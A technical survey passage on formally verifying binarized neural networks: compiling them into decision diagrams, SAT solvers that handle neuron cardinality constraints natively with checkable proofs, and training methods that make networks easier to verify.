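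## 2017–2021: Compiling binarized networks into decision diagrams

Each query in these experiments needed its own solver run. A SAT solver also stops at the first counterexample, so it does not show whether a network fails on one nearby image or on half of them. The alternative is to translate the network once into a form that makes many queries fast. Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, a UCLA thesis, calls this compiling the classifier. Compilation can be very slow, but many queries then take time linear or quadratic in the size of the compiled form.

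### Decision diagrams and the questions they make easy

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a graph in which each node tests one true/false variable. The node's two edges, one for each value, lead to another test or to a final answer of 0 or 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order. A reduced diagram has no duplicate nodes and no test whose two edges lead to the same place.

A neuron with three inputs is small enough to compile by hand. Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, use one with weights −1, −1 and 1 and bias 0.16. It outputs 1 when at least two of the literals ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true. If l₁, l₂ and l₃ stand for these literals, the diagram has four nodes:

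| Node | Still needed | Test | If true | If false | Share of inputs leading to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | l₁ | go to B | go to C | 1/2 |
| B | 1 of 2 | l₂ | output 1 | go to D | 3/4 |
| C | 2 of 2 | l₂ | go to D | output 0 | 1/4 |
| D | 1 of 1 | l₃ | output 1 | output 0 | 1/2 |

A full tree of tests would have seven nodes. The diagram is smaller because "true, then false" and "false, then true" leave the same requirement, so both lead to D. Testing ¬x₁ is the same as testing x₁ with the two edges swapped, so negative weights add no nodes.

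The last column shows how to count solutions by working from the bottom up. The share at each node is the average of the values at the ends of its two edges. C's share, for example, is the average of 1/2 and 0. The share at A is 1/2, so the neuron outputs 1 for four of its eight inputs. The calculation visits each node once, even if the diagram covers billions of inputs. Nobody knows a comparably efficient way to count the solutions of a CNF formula.

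A similar pass finds the smallest number of input bits that must flip to change the output. Following the edge that matches the given input adds no flips, and following the other edge adds one. The robustness of that input is the fewest flips on any path to the opposite output. For an input that makes l₁ and l₂ true and l₃ false, the minimum from A to 0 is one flip.

Shih lists other questions that take polynomial time on an OBDD:

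- Two reduced diagrams with the same variable order represent the same function only if they are identical. In a software package that stores each node once, comparing them takes constant time.
- An input is irrelevant if no node of the reduced diagram tests it.
- Checking that turning inputs on never changes the output from 1 to 0 takes quadratic time.

A sentential decision diagram (SDD) generalizes the OBDD by testing a group of variables at once. Each node splits its variables into two groups and lists cases for the first group, exactly one of which is true for any input. Each case comes with a condition on the second group. For "at least 2 of 4", with two variables in each group, there are three cases. If neither of the first two variables is true, both of the others must be. If exactly one is true, at least one of the others must be. If both are true, the others can take any values.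 Counting is again easy because the cases do not overlap, so the number of inputs that satisfy the constraint is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 11 out of 16.

An OBDD is the special case of an SDD in which the first group always has a single variable. According to Shih, SDDs support almost all the efficient operations of OBDDs, including those the thesis needs for explanations and robustness. In *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, Bova (2016) constructed a family of functions whose SDDs grow polynomially with the number of variables while their OBDDs grow exponentially.

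### From one neuron to a network

The hand-made diagram generalizes to a grid. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds this grid for "at least k of n". A node's row gives the number of literals that still have to be true, and its column gives the number that may still be false. A true literal leads to the next row and a false one to the next column. The grid has k(n − k + 1) nodes, which is 2 × 2 = 4 for the small neuron and at most about n²/4 for large n. A neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 needs 154,056 nodes, about half the number of auxiliary variables in its sequential counter.

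The grid depends on all weights having the same size. With real weights, each combination of inputs can produce a different partial sum, so there can be 2ᵏ sums after k inputs. The remaining n − k inputs can distinguish only about 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them, so the diagram can have on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. Shih reports this bound for naive Bayes classifiers, which on a logarithmic scale are neurons with real weights. If the weights are integers whose absolute values add up to W, there are at most 2W + 1 different sums at each step. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) builds diagrams for single neurons with real weights using boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many simple rules into an accurate one.

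The main difficulty is combining neurons. A diagram for a whole layer reads each input once, so it may need a separate node for every combination of the neurons' running counts. With W neurons and thresholds of at most R, there can be (R + 1)^W combinations after each input. Ten neurons with a threshold of 32 allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Later layers do not raise this bound, because the first layer's outputs determine theirs.

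No method can avoid this growth in every case unless P = NP. Cheng and colleagues' reduction turns any SAT problem into a layer of neurons, and one more neuron can check that all of them output −1. An OBDD or SDD of that network would immediately show whether the SAT problem has a solution. A method that compiled every network in polynomial time would therefore solve SAT in polynomial time.

The diagram's size also depends on the order of the variables. A single binarized neuron needs the same number of nodes in any order, because its output depends only on how many inputs match their weights. But suppose a network has ten neurons, each of which outputs 1 only when both inputs in its own pair are true, and the network outputs 1 when any of these neurons does. If the diagram tests the two inputs of each pair one after the other, it has 20 nodes. If it tests the first input of every pair before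 any of the second inputs, it has 2,046. Zhang and colleagues note that finding the best order is NP-hard.

Sometimes, though, combining neurons makes the function simpler. The neuron from the hand-made example belongs to a network that Bertossi and León use as an illustration. It has three inputs, three hidden neurons and an output neuron:

- h₁ is true if at least two of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true.
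- h₂ is true if at least two of ¬x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ are true.
- h₃ is true if at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true.
- The output is 1 if at least two of h₁, h₂ and ¬h₃ are true.

Since h₃ is always the opposite of h₂, two of the three votes (h₂ and ¬h₃) are always equal and determine the output. The network is therefore equivalent to the single neuron h₂, and its OBDD has four nodes.

### Learning a diagram by asking questions

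Shih, working with Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi, avoided combining neurons by learning the diagram from the network's behaviour. The method adapts an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata. The learner can ask for the network's output on a particular input, which only requires running the network. It can also propose a diagram and ask whether it is correct. The procedure is as follows:

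1. Start with a trivial diagram, such as one that always answers 0.
2. Translate the diagram into clauses, five per node, and combine them with the network's clauses in an equivalence check restricted to the region of interest.
3. Run a SAT solver. If there is no solution, the diagram is correct on the whole region and the procedure ends.
4. Otherwise, the solution is an input on which the two disagree. Run the network on further inputs to find a node that wrongly merges two situations, split that node and return to step 2.

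The region contains all images that differ from a chosen image in at most r pixels, and the diagram may give wrong answers outside it. An engineer who later wants a larger region can start from the existing diagram.

Shih tested the method on handwritten digits from the USPS dataset, reduced to black and white, with networks that distinguish 0 from 8. One was a binarized network with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons, two outputs and 94% accuracy. The other was a convolutional network with 256 inputs and 97% accuracy, whose design follows *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits* (Choi, Shi and colleagues, 2019). It has real-valued weights, but after training a step function replaces each smooth activation, so every neuron outputs one bit. Shih also tried a drawing of a smile, which is neither digit. Each compilation was limited to one hour.

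| Network | Image | Flipped pixels, up to | Inputs in region | OBDD nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized, 64 inputs | digit 0 | 5 | 8.3 million | 0 | 2 s |
| Binarized, 64 inputs | digit 0 | 7 | 704 million | 2,202 | 36 min |
| Binarized, 64 inputs | digit 8 | 7 | 704 million | 2,431 | 53 min |
| Binarized, 64 inputs | smile | 4 | 679,121 | 6,048 | 56 min |
| Convolutional, 256 inputs | digit 0 | 6 | 378 billion | 1,469 | 7.5 min |

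A diagram with 0 nodes is a constant, which proves that the network is robust in that region. The smile needed the largest diagram for the smallest region. Shih suggests that a network's behaviour may have less structure around an image unlike its training data.

Of the 377,519,940,289 images within six pixels of the digit 0, the convolutional network misclassifies exactly 20,413,779, or 0.005%. For the digit 8, the share is 0.05%. Counting the misclassified images distinguishes these two cases, which a SAT solver would have reported simply as "not robust".

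Learning a diagram of N nodes takes up to N SAT queries and about 6N² runs of the network, or some 35 million runs for 2,431 nodes. Shih found that the SAT queries were the main bottleneck and that the network runs became another as the diagrams grew.

### Building the diagram from the neurons

Zhang and colleagues' tool, BDD4BNN, again uses the network's structure. It first builds a diagram of the input region, which is itself a cardinality constraint on the number of changed pixels. It then compiles the first block by combining the grids of its neurons, and computes which output patterns the block can produce from inputs in the region. The next block's diagram only has to cover these patterns. After joining two blocks, the tool eliminates the variables between them. The final result is one diagram for each class. Combining the neurons of a block by halves instead of one at a time made the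 construction about twice as fast.

The experiments used twelve binarized networks trained on black-and-white versions of the MNIST digits, most of them shrunk, with a limit of eight hours per compilation. BDD4BNN could compile only tiny networks for all possible inputs. A network with 16 inputs and 32 hidden neurons compiled in less than a second into a diagram with 18,864 nodes. One with 36 inputs and two hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons took three hours and produced 153 million nodes, and one with 64 inputs and 10 hidden neurons ran out of time. The four networks that BDD4BNN could compile completely had accuracies of 12% to 29%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

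Restricting the input to images near a given one made much larger networks feasible. The table gives averages over ten test images, one per digit.

| Inputs, then neurons per layer | Accuracy | Nodes, up to 4 flips | Time, up to 4 flips | Time, up to 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 10, 10 | 49% | 36,796 | 0.1 s | 3 s |
| 100, 100, 10 | 75% | 1.6 million | 11 min | out of memory |
| 100, 100, 50, 10 | 77% | 2.0 million | 24 min | out of memory |
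| 784, 30, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 88% | 86,413 | 7 s | 4 min |
| 784, 50, 50, 50, 50, 10 | 87% | 493,820 | 17 s | 3 h, one time-out |

For the network with 784 inputs and 30 neurons in its first layer, the four-minute compilation covers about 3 × 10¹⁴ images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer probably has the largest effect on the computation needed, which fits the bound (R + 1)^W. A larger input may even help. Flipping six pixels changes a neuron's count by at most six, so a neuron whose count is further than that from its threshold is constant in the region. This probably applies to more neurons with 784 inputs than with 100.

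BDD4BNN was also much faster than learning by queries. Zhang and colleagues report that learning by queries took 403 seconds on Shih's network with five hidden neurons, while BDD4BNN took about 3 seconds on their own network with ten, both for up to six flips. BDD4BNN also counted misclassified images 5 to 1,340 times faster than an approximate SAT-based counter.

The most accurate network in the table was robust to any six pixel flips on eight of the ten images. It misclassified the unmodified image of a 5, and a single flip could change its answer for the 1. All the misclassified images within two pixels of that 1 were classified as a 2, so a user concerned only about confusion with a 7, for example, has an exact guarantee for that region.

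Zhang and colleagues can also use the diagrams' exact counts to search for the distance at which errors become common. For a digit 0, the network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer was completely robust only to a single flip, but with up to four flips it misclassified at most 3% of the images.

### Explanations, reuse and the limits of size

A compiled diagram can also help explain individual decisions. Shih computes minimal sets of pixels that, when fixed, guarantee the class whatever the values of the others. For the convolutional network and the digit 0, fixing 12 of the 256 pixels guaranteed the class, but only for images within six pixel flips of the original. Zhang and colleagues also compute essential features, the pixel values shared by all images in the region that the network assigns to a class. These values are necessary for the class but, unlike Shih's sets, need not be sufficient.

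Compilation is most useful when there are many such questions about the same network. Bertossi and León use it for Shap scores, which measure how much each input contributed to a decision. The score is a weighted average, over all subsets of the other inputs, of how much the expected output changes when the input's value becomes known. Computing it is very hard in general, but takes polynomial time on circuits in which at most one part of every OR can be true at a time and the parts of every AND share no inputs, provided the inputs are statistically independent. OBDDs and SDDs have this structure. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) points out that results for such circuits extend to compiled binarized networks, but that compilation can require a lot of computation.

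Bertossi and León compiled a network that classifies blocks of Californian housing as high-value or low-value. They translated it into CNF, then into an SDD, and finally into a deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuit. They avoided the sequential counter's auxiliary variables, which would have made the circuit unsuitable for computing Shap scores. Computing the scores from the circuit gave the same results as using the original network and was far faster. However, the network had only 13 inputs and one hidden layer of 13 neurons.

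Compiling a network also lets researchers average its robustness over all inputs instead of a few test images. The UCLA group did this in 2020 with SDDs of digit classifiers and found that two networks trained on the same data could both be very accurate but differ greatly in robustness.

The main drawback of compilation is size, because the diagram must fit in memory. The successful examples have small images, narrow layers or only a few flipped pixels. Zhang and colleagues observe that a CNF formula, unlike a diagram, takes little computation to build but a lot for each counting query. Compiling a diagram is usually not worthwhile for a single yes/no question. For quantitative questions, it competes with counting tools that don't need a diagram, including those of Yang and colleagues.

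In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran the diagram operations and the encoding of each block in parallel. This made large compilations significantly faster, but the largest networks they report are the same size as in 2021, with four internal blocks, 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs.

Theory supports the view that width is the obstacle. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) translate binarized networks into tensor trains, which are chains of small arrays, one per input, that multiply together to give the output. They prove that computing Shap scores takes polynomial time if the network's width is fixed, but remains hard if only the depth is fixed. If the neurons' thresholds are also small, the computation is efficient even for very large networks. This suggests that networks meant to be compiled should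 be narrow and deep.

*From Constraints to Causality* (2026) uses a related translation, turning a binarized network into a Petri net, a graph in which tokens move between places as the computation proceeds. Unlike an OBDD, which keeps only the relation between inputs and outputs, the Petri net keeps the intermediate steps, so engineers can trace how a fault spreads through the network. The paper presents this approach as a complement to existing verification methods.

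ACAS-Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose rules are stored in large lookup tables. Researchers had trained neural networks to replace the tables and proved safety properties of some of these networks with Reluplex, a verifier for real-valued networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compiles the tables directly, without a neural network, into decision diagrams that give the same advice in every listed situation. Several of the properties proved for the networks turned out to be false for the tables, and the diagrams provided a concrete encounter as a counterexample to each.

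## From 2020: Solvers that handle cardinality constraints directly, and proofs that can be checked

When a SAT solver, rather than a compiled diagram, answers a yes/no question, most of the formula consists of counters. For a neuron with n literals and a bound of b, a sequential counter needs on the order of n·b auxiliary variables and clauses, while a cardinality network needs on the order of n·log²b. A cardinality network is a circuit that sorts the literals, true ones first, but only far enough to determine the first few positions. At least b literals are true exactly when the literal in position b is true.

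Leaving out constant factors, this is about 58,000 instead of 307,000 for a neuron with 784 inputs and a bound of 392. The advantage disappears for small bounds, since both formulas give 4n when b is 4 and 16n when b is 16. Jia and Rinard tried both encodings on two networks with low bounds. Cardinality networks were faster on the smaller network (0.034 seconds per query against 0.060) and slower on the larger (0.388 against 0.242). In 2017, Cheng and colleagues had tried sorting networks in place of their counting circuits and found no benefit.

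Jia and Rinard therefore dropped the encoding altogether. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps each neuron as a single constraint and does the counting itself.

### Counting inside the solver

MiniSatCS extends MiniSat, a compact and highly optimized SAT solver. Branching, unit propagation and clause learning work with any kind of constraint, not just clauses, as long as the solver can detect when some values force others and can express the reason as a clause.

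For a neuron v ⇔ (l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ D), four rules are enough. Two of them infer the output from the inputs:

- If D literals are true, v must be true.
- If n − D + 1 literals are false, v must be false.

The other two infer inputs from the output:

- If v is true and n − D literals are false, all remaining literals must be true.
- If v is false and D − 1 literals are true, all remaining literals must be false.

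The neuron in the sequential counter example has weights (1, −1, −1, 1), so its literals are x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃ and x₄, and D = 2. If x₁ is true and x₃ is false, two literals are true, so the output is true whatever the other inputs are. If instead only the output has been assigned, as false, and the solver then sets x₁ to true, one literal is true. That is D − 1, the most a false output allows, so the other three literals must be false, which makes x₂ and x₃ true and x₄ false.

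To apply the rules, MiniSatCS keeps counts of each neuron's true and false literals. It updates these counts whenever one of the neuron's variables gains or loses a value, so it never has to scan all of a neuron's inputs to see whether a rule applies. A neuron with 784 inputs is stored as 785 literals, a threshold and the counts, with no auxiliary variables.

Clause learning needs a reason for each inferred value. In the example, x₁ and ¬x₃ forced v to be true, and the reason is the clause (¬x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ v). This clause belongs to the direct encoding without auxiliary variables, which is far too large to write out for most neurons. MiniSatCS in effect uses that encoding but writes out only the clauses that the search needs.

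The four rules reach the same conclusions as unit propagation on a sequential counter, but each inference is faster because it does not go through the counter's many intermediate variables. Without those variables, however, a learned clause cannot express a partial count, such as "at least 3 of the first 10 literals are true".

### Two inequalities per neuron

There was another way to avoid auxiliary variables. A pseudo-Boolean solver accepts linear inequalities with integer coefficients over 0/1 variables, and two of these describe a neuron:

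l₁ + … + lₙ + D(1 − v) ≥ D

l₁ + … + lₙ ≤ D − 1 + (n − D + 1)v

If v = 1, the first inequality requires at least D true literals, and the second allows up to n, so it always holds. If v = 0, the first always holds, and the second allows at most D − 1 true literals.

A solver that propagates such inequalities makes the same four inferences. If n − D + 1 literals are false, the remaining D − 1 cannot sum to D, so the first inequality forces 1 − v to be 1, which makes v false. If v is true and n − D literals are false, exactly D literals remain, and the same inequality forces them all to be true. The second inequality gives the other two inferences in the same way.

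When Jia and Rinard submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the main objection was to their claim that MiniSatCS was the first extension to handle reified cardinality constraints. One of the four reviewers replied that pseudo-Boolean and constraint programming solvers could already handle cardinality constraints without auxiliary variables, that some of these solvers were themselves extensions of MiniSat, and that the experiments had left them out. Another reviewer agreed that alternatives existed but still saw merit in applying the idea to binarized networks.

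The meta-review, which summarizes the discussion of Jia and Rinard's paper, largely accepts the technical point. It cites a 2018 paper on RoundingSat, a pseudo-Boolean solver that propagates linear inequalities directly, and notes that reifying a constraint adds little difficulty because two inequalities are enough. The critical reviewer expected a smaller speed-up against that baseline. The other reviewers considered the comparison with methods previously used on binarized networks valid. The meta-review concludes that claiming to be faster than applicable solvers in general would require more benchmarking, and asks Jia and Rinard to narrow their claims to binarized networks.

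In the final version, Jia and Rinard no longer present the solver as the first of its kind, and they add RoundingSat and cardinality networks to the experiments. They also released their code, including the commands for rerunning the RoundingSat tests.

### How much faster the direct method is

The main solver comparison uses a fully connected MNIST network with layers of 500, 300, 200, 100 and 10 neurons and an accuracy of 97.14%. Only about 18,000 of its roughly 620,000 weights are non-zero, and inputs with zero weight are left out of the count. Each solver had one hour per query to find a misclassified image near a test image. Jia and Rinard report that MiniSatCS was several orders of magnitude faster than RoundingSat, MiniSat with either encoding, and Z3, a general SMT solver that turns the counts into sorting circuits.

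The comparison also includes published times from Narodytska's group for a network of the same shape, obtained with the SAT solver Glucose and sequential counters. MiniSatCS was again faster by orders of magnitude, but the networks differed as well as the solvers. The older network had different weights, reduced each pixel to one bit and reached 95.2% accuracy.

For convolutional networks, Jia and Rinard give exact times for several solvers on the same network. The table shows mean seconds per query over 40 test images, counting queries that reached the one-hour limit as 3,600 seconds. Every network except the third was trained in a way meant to keep the neurons' bounds low.

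| Network | MiniSatCS | RoundingSat | Z3 | MiniSat, sequential counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large, ordinary images | 0.664 | 33.9 | 146.6 | 225.9 |
| MNIST, large, trained on attacks | 0.005 | 0.088 | 0.530 | 0.242 |
| CIFAR-10, small, ordinary images | 0.267 | 0.361 | 411.6 | 327.3 |
| CIFAR-10, large, ordinary images | 1.415 | 19.2 | 3,515 | 168.1 |

MiniSatCS had the lowest mean time in every case that Jia and Rinard tested, by factors of 1.35 to more than 5,000. The factor was largest against MiniSat with sequential counters and smallest against RoundingSat, in the third row of the table. The reviewer was right that a solver with native support for inequalities is the harder baseline, although RoundingSat was 14 to 51 times slower than MiniSatCS in the other three rows.

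### Why an answer needs a proof

If a solver finds a misclassified image, anyone can confirm it by running the network, but if the solver reports that no such image exists, the user has to trust a complicated, heavily optimized program. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that tools in the annual neural network verification competitions have repeatedly given wrong answers.

The standard remedy in SAT solving is for the solver to write down every clause it learns. A separate program, the proof checker, then checks each clause in order. It assumes all the clause's literals are false and applies unit propagation to the clauses it has already accepted. If this produces a conflict, the new clause follows from the old ones. A proof of unsatisfiability ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The checker does not need to search, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

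MiniSatCS could not produce such proofs, because many of its clauses follow from a neuron's count and the standard proof format only covers inferences from clauses. Yang and colleagues built CryptoMiniSat-BNN, which can produce them. It extends CryptoMiniSat, which Cheng and colleagues had used, and applies the same four rules as MiniSatCS.

CryptoMiniSat-BNN also gives smaller reasons. Suppose a neuron has 100 literals and D = 40, and the solver finds that v is false although 60 literals are true. MiniSatCS puts v and all 60 literals into the conflict clause. Any 40 of them already contradict v being false, so CryptoMiniSat-BNN uses only 40. Removing a literal from a clause doubles the number of assignments it rules out, so the shorter clause here rules out about a million times as many. Without proof logging, CryptoMiniSat-BNN was about twice as fast as MiniSatCS on a benchmark of 960 robustness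 queries. Both solved every query, but the slowest took 75 seconds with CryptoMiniSat-BNN and 309 with MiniSatCS.

The new proof format adds a kind of step that contains a clause, the number of the neuron that implies it, and any single-literal clauses needed for the inference. The checker assumes that the clause is false, counts the neuron's true and false literals, and looks for a contradiction. The solver records these steps only for clauses it used to analyse a conflict, which keeps the proof short.

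Yang and colleagues formally verified the checker with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct, so the guarantee extends to the checker's machine code. Before the proof reaches the checker, another program adds hints about which earlier clauses each step uses. Users don't have to trust the solver or this program, because the checker rejects any step that does not follow. The proof format cannot express two simplification techniques, so the solver has to do without them. One replaces a variable inside a neuron with an equivalent variable.

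A valid proof shows only that the formula has no solution. If the formula does not describe the network correctly, the proof does not verify the network. Such encoding mistakes are easier to make when neurons are translated into clauses. The first version of Narodytska and colleagues' paper printed faulty counter clauses, and a program that used them could have produced valid proofs about the wrong network. CryptoMiniSat-BNN's input needs no counter clauses because it describes each neuron in one line, with its literals, threshold and output. The proof still does not cover the calculation of the threshold from the batch normalization constants.

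### A short refutation

Yang and colleagues illustrate the format with a neuron that has three inputs:

x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 ⇔ x₄

In the input file, this neuron is written as `b 1 -2 3 0 2 4 0`. The `b` marks a neuron, the numbers before the first zero are its literals, and the next two numbers are its threshold and output. A sequential counter for the same neuron would need 6 auxiliary variables and 19 clauses.

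The example also contains the clauses (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) and (¬x₄), and a parity constraint that requires an odd number of x₁, x₂ and x₃ to be true. Since x₄ is false, at most one of the literals x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ can be true. The refutation takes seven steps.

| Step | Result | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) | Neuron: x₁ and x₃ would be two true literals |
| 2 | (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) | Neuron: ¬x₂ and x₃ would be two true literals |
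| 3 | (¬x₃) | If x₃ were true, steps 1 and 2 would make x₁ false and x₂ true, which violates (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) |
| 4 | (¬x₁) | Step 3 and (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) |
| 5 | (¬x₂) | Step 4 and (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) |
| 6 | (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) | Parity: zero true variables would be an even number |
| 7 | Empty clause | Steps 3 to 6 contradict each other |

Only steps 1 and 2 need the new rule. For step 1, the checker assumes x₁ and x₃ are true. The count is then at least 2, so x₄ must be true, which contradicts (¬x₄).

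### The certified results of 2025

The benchmark's 960 queries test local robustness to a given number of flipped input bits. Only 125 are unsatisfiable, meaning the network is robust. The other 835 have counterexamples, which are easy to check without a proof. Yang and colleagues ran three combinations of solver and checker on the 125, with a limit of 500 seconds for each program. The last column gives the mean solving time with proof logging, counting each time-out as 1,000 seconds.

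| Form of the neurons | Solver and checker | Solved | Certified | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | CaDiCaL, cake_lpr | 77 | 77 | 478 s |
| Pseudo-Boolean inequalities | RoundingSat, VeriPB | 123 | 67 | 72 s |
| Native neurons | CryptoMiniSat-BNN, cake_xlrup-BNN | 125 | 124 | 16 s |

RoundingSat solved almost as many queries as CryptoMiniSat-BNN and was about three times slower on those that both solved. This gap is far smaller than in most of the 2020 comparisons and fits the critical reviewer's expectation. The pseudo-Boolean route fell behind mainly in proof checking, because VeriPB confirmed little more than half of RoundingSat's proofs within the time limit. With checking included, the native route was 18 times faster than the pseudo-Boolean route and 9 times faster than the clausal route, in each case on queries that both routes completed. Unlike the other two checkers,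 the version of VeriPB in this test was not formally verified.

Certification also exposed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN. When a neuron's output is false, the solver rewrites "fewer than D literals are true" as "at least n − D + 1 of their negations are true", to give every neuron the same form. The buggy version negated the literals but did not update the records used to decide whether an assignment counts as true or false. In the three-input neuron with x₄ false, at least two of ¬x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ must be true. If x₁ becomes false, ¬x₁ is true and only one more is needed. With the outdated records, the solver would count ¬x₁ as false and infer that x₂ and ¬x₃ must both be true.

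Unjustified inferences like this can rule out real counterexamples, so the solver may report that a faulty network is robust. Yang and colleagues found the bug when they ran benchmarks through the proof checker, and they say ordinary testing would not easily have found it.

The parity constraint in the small example comes from approximate counting, which estimates how many inputs in a region the network misclassifies without building a decision diagram. The counter adds random parity constraints, each of which removes about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to list. If 50 solutions remain after 12 constraints, the estimate is 50 × 2¹², or 204,800. With Yang and colleagues' settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80%. The certificate lists the remaining solutions, and the checker obtains a proof that there are no others.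 With native neurons, 827 of the 960 counts were fully certified (86%), compared with 41 (4%) when the neurons were encoded as clauses. The clausal version finished 663 counts, but its certificates had to record a value for every auxiliary variable in every solution, and few passed the checker within the 5,000-second limit.

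## From 2020: Training binarized networks that are easy to verify

Solving time depends on the network as well as the solver. Jia and Rinard trained two small convolutional networks of the same shape on MNIST, changing only the training method. The networks had almost the same accuracy (97.6% and 97.4%) and share of zero weights (81% and 84%). MiniSatCS, the solver that counts literals directly, averaged 756 seconds per query on one network and 0.002 seconds on the other.

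### What makes a network's formula hard

In *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for features of binarized networks that slow down SAT solvers and found two in individual neurons.

Standard binarized networks are dense. None of their weights is 0, so every input to a neuron appears as a literal in that neuron's constraint. The size of a sequential counter is roughly proportional to the number of literals times the bound, so halving the literals cuts the counter to about a quarter of its size if the bound also halves.

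Each neuron is also an equivalence, which limits what the solver can infer. Take the neuron v ⇔ (¬x₀ + ¬x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2) and suppose x₀ is true. If v is also true, the solver can infer that x₁ is false and x₂ is true. If v has no value yet, it can infer nothing, because every choice of x₁ and x₂ is consistent with some value of v. Nearly all constraints in the formula have this form, so the solver has to make many guesses before it reaches a conflict.

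Narodytska and colleagues also discuss structures larger than a single neuron. Neurons in the same layer could share partial sums, but an ordinary network's weights follow no pattern, so few sums can be shared. A solver could also work through the layers in order instead of jumping between them. Their experiments test only changes to the neurons.

### Zero weights and stable neurons

To reduce density, they used ternary quantization, which allows a weight to be 0. Training keeps a real number w for each weight, and the network computes with

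a = sign(w) if |w| ≥ T, and a = 0 otherwise

where T is 0.03 or 0.04. An input with weight 0 drops out of the constraint. A neuron with weights (1, −1, 1) might need two of the literals x₀, ¬x₁ and x₂ to be true. If ternary quantization changes the weights to (1, 0, 0), the whole neuron can shrink to v ⇔ x₀. An L1 penalty, which charges the network for the absolute size of its weights, pushes more of them below T.

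For the equivalences, they adapted a technique from real-valued networks called stabilization. It computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the neuron's value before the sign function, over all permitted inputs. If l and u have the same sign, the output is constant, and the encoder can replace the neuron with a fixed value. To make this happen more often, training adds the following term to the quantity it minimizes:

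−tanh(1 + l·u)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Bounds of 2 and 4 give a term of about −1, which training rewards, while bounds of −2 and 3 give about +1. On average, roughly 40% of the neurons became stable.

The test networks had 623,000 weights and the same layer sizes as the fully connected network in Jia and Rinard's solver comparison. The table gives the results for MNIST, with average formula sizes for changes of up to 5 grey levels.

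| Training | Accuracy | Non-zero weights | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 623,000 | mostly out of memory | |
| Ternary | 96.4% | 32,000 | 63,000 | 224,000 |
| Ternary, stabilized | 95.9% | 32,000 | 42,000 | 146,000 |
| Ternary, L1 | 96.0% | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Ternary, L1, stabilized | 95.2% | 20,000 | 11,000 | 33,000 |

Ternary weights made the largest difference. The solver mostly ran out of memory on the ordinary networks, but with ternary weights it decided at least 95% of the queries within 100 seconds in all but one setting. Accuracy on MNIST barely fell. The ternary networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones by two percentage points on pictures of clothing and by four on digits with photographic backgrounds. The L1 penalty helped a lot on MNIST and slightly on the other two datasets. Stabilization made the solver three to six times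 faster.

However, a network that is easier to verify can also be less robust. On MNIST with changes of up to 5 grey levels, 13 of 100 images had a counterexample when the network used ternary weights and the L1 penalty. Adding stabilization raised the number to 43.

### Spreading the zeros evenly

Jia and Rinard found that ternary quantization puts most of the zeros in a convolutional network's fully connected layers, which hold most of the weights. A zero in a convolutional layer would shrink the formula more, because the layer uses each weight at many positions in the image and the formula needs a literal for each use. The table shows this for the two networks from the start of the section. The connection counts are calculated from the layer sizes, ignoring the borders of the image.

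| Layer | Weights | Uses of each weight | Zeros, ternary | Zeros, BinMask | Connections, ternary | Connections, BinMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 256 | 196 | 16% | 91% | 42,000 | 4,500 |
| Convolution 2 | 8,192 | 49 | 40% | 90% | 241,000 | 40,000 |
| Fully connected 1 | 156,800 | 1 | 84% | 83% | 25,000 | 27,000 |
| Fully connected 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 36% | 92% | 640 | 80 |

The ternary network has about 309,000 connections and the other network about 71,000, although the overall share of zero weights is similar in both. In the second convolutional layer, neurons average about 154 literals in the ternary network and 26 in the other.

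BinMask, the training method behind the second network, gives each weight W a separate mask weight M:

a = sign(W) · (sign(M) + 1)/2

The second factor is 1 if M is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so W determines only the connection's sign, and M determines whether it exists. All mask weights start positive, so the network starts dense. Training steadily shrinks the positive mask weights, which gradually removes the less important connections without a threshold T to tune.

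The drop in mean time from 756 to 0.002 seconds was measured on 40 test images. Six of the 40 queries on the ternary network reached the one-hour limit, and they account for 540 of the 756 seconds. The median still fell by a factor of about 2,000, from 4.3 seconds to 0.002. The networks were equally accurate but differed in robustness. The solver proved robustness for about half of the images with BinMask and for none with ternary weights. On CIFAR-10, the mean time for the same small architecture fell from 0.267 seconds to 0.003.

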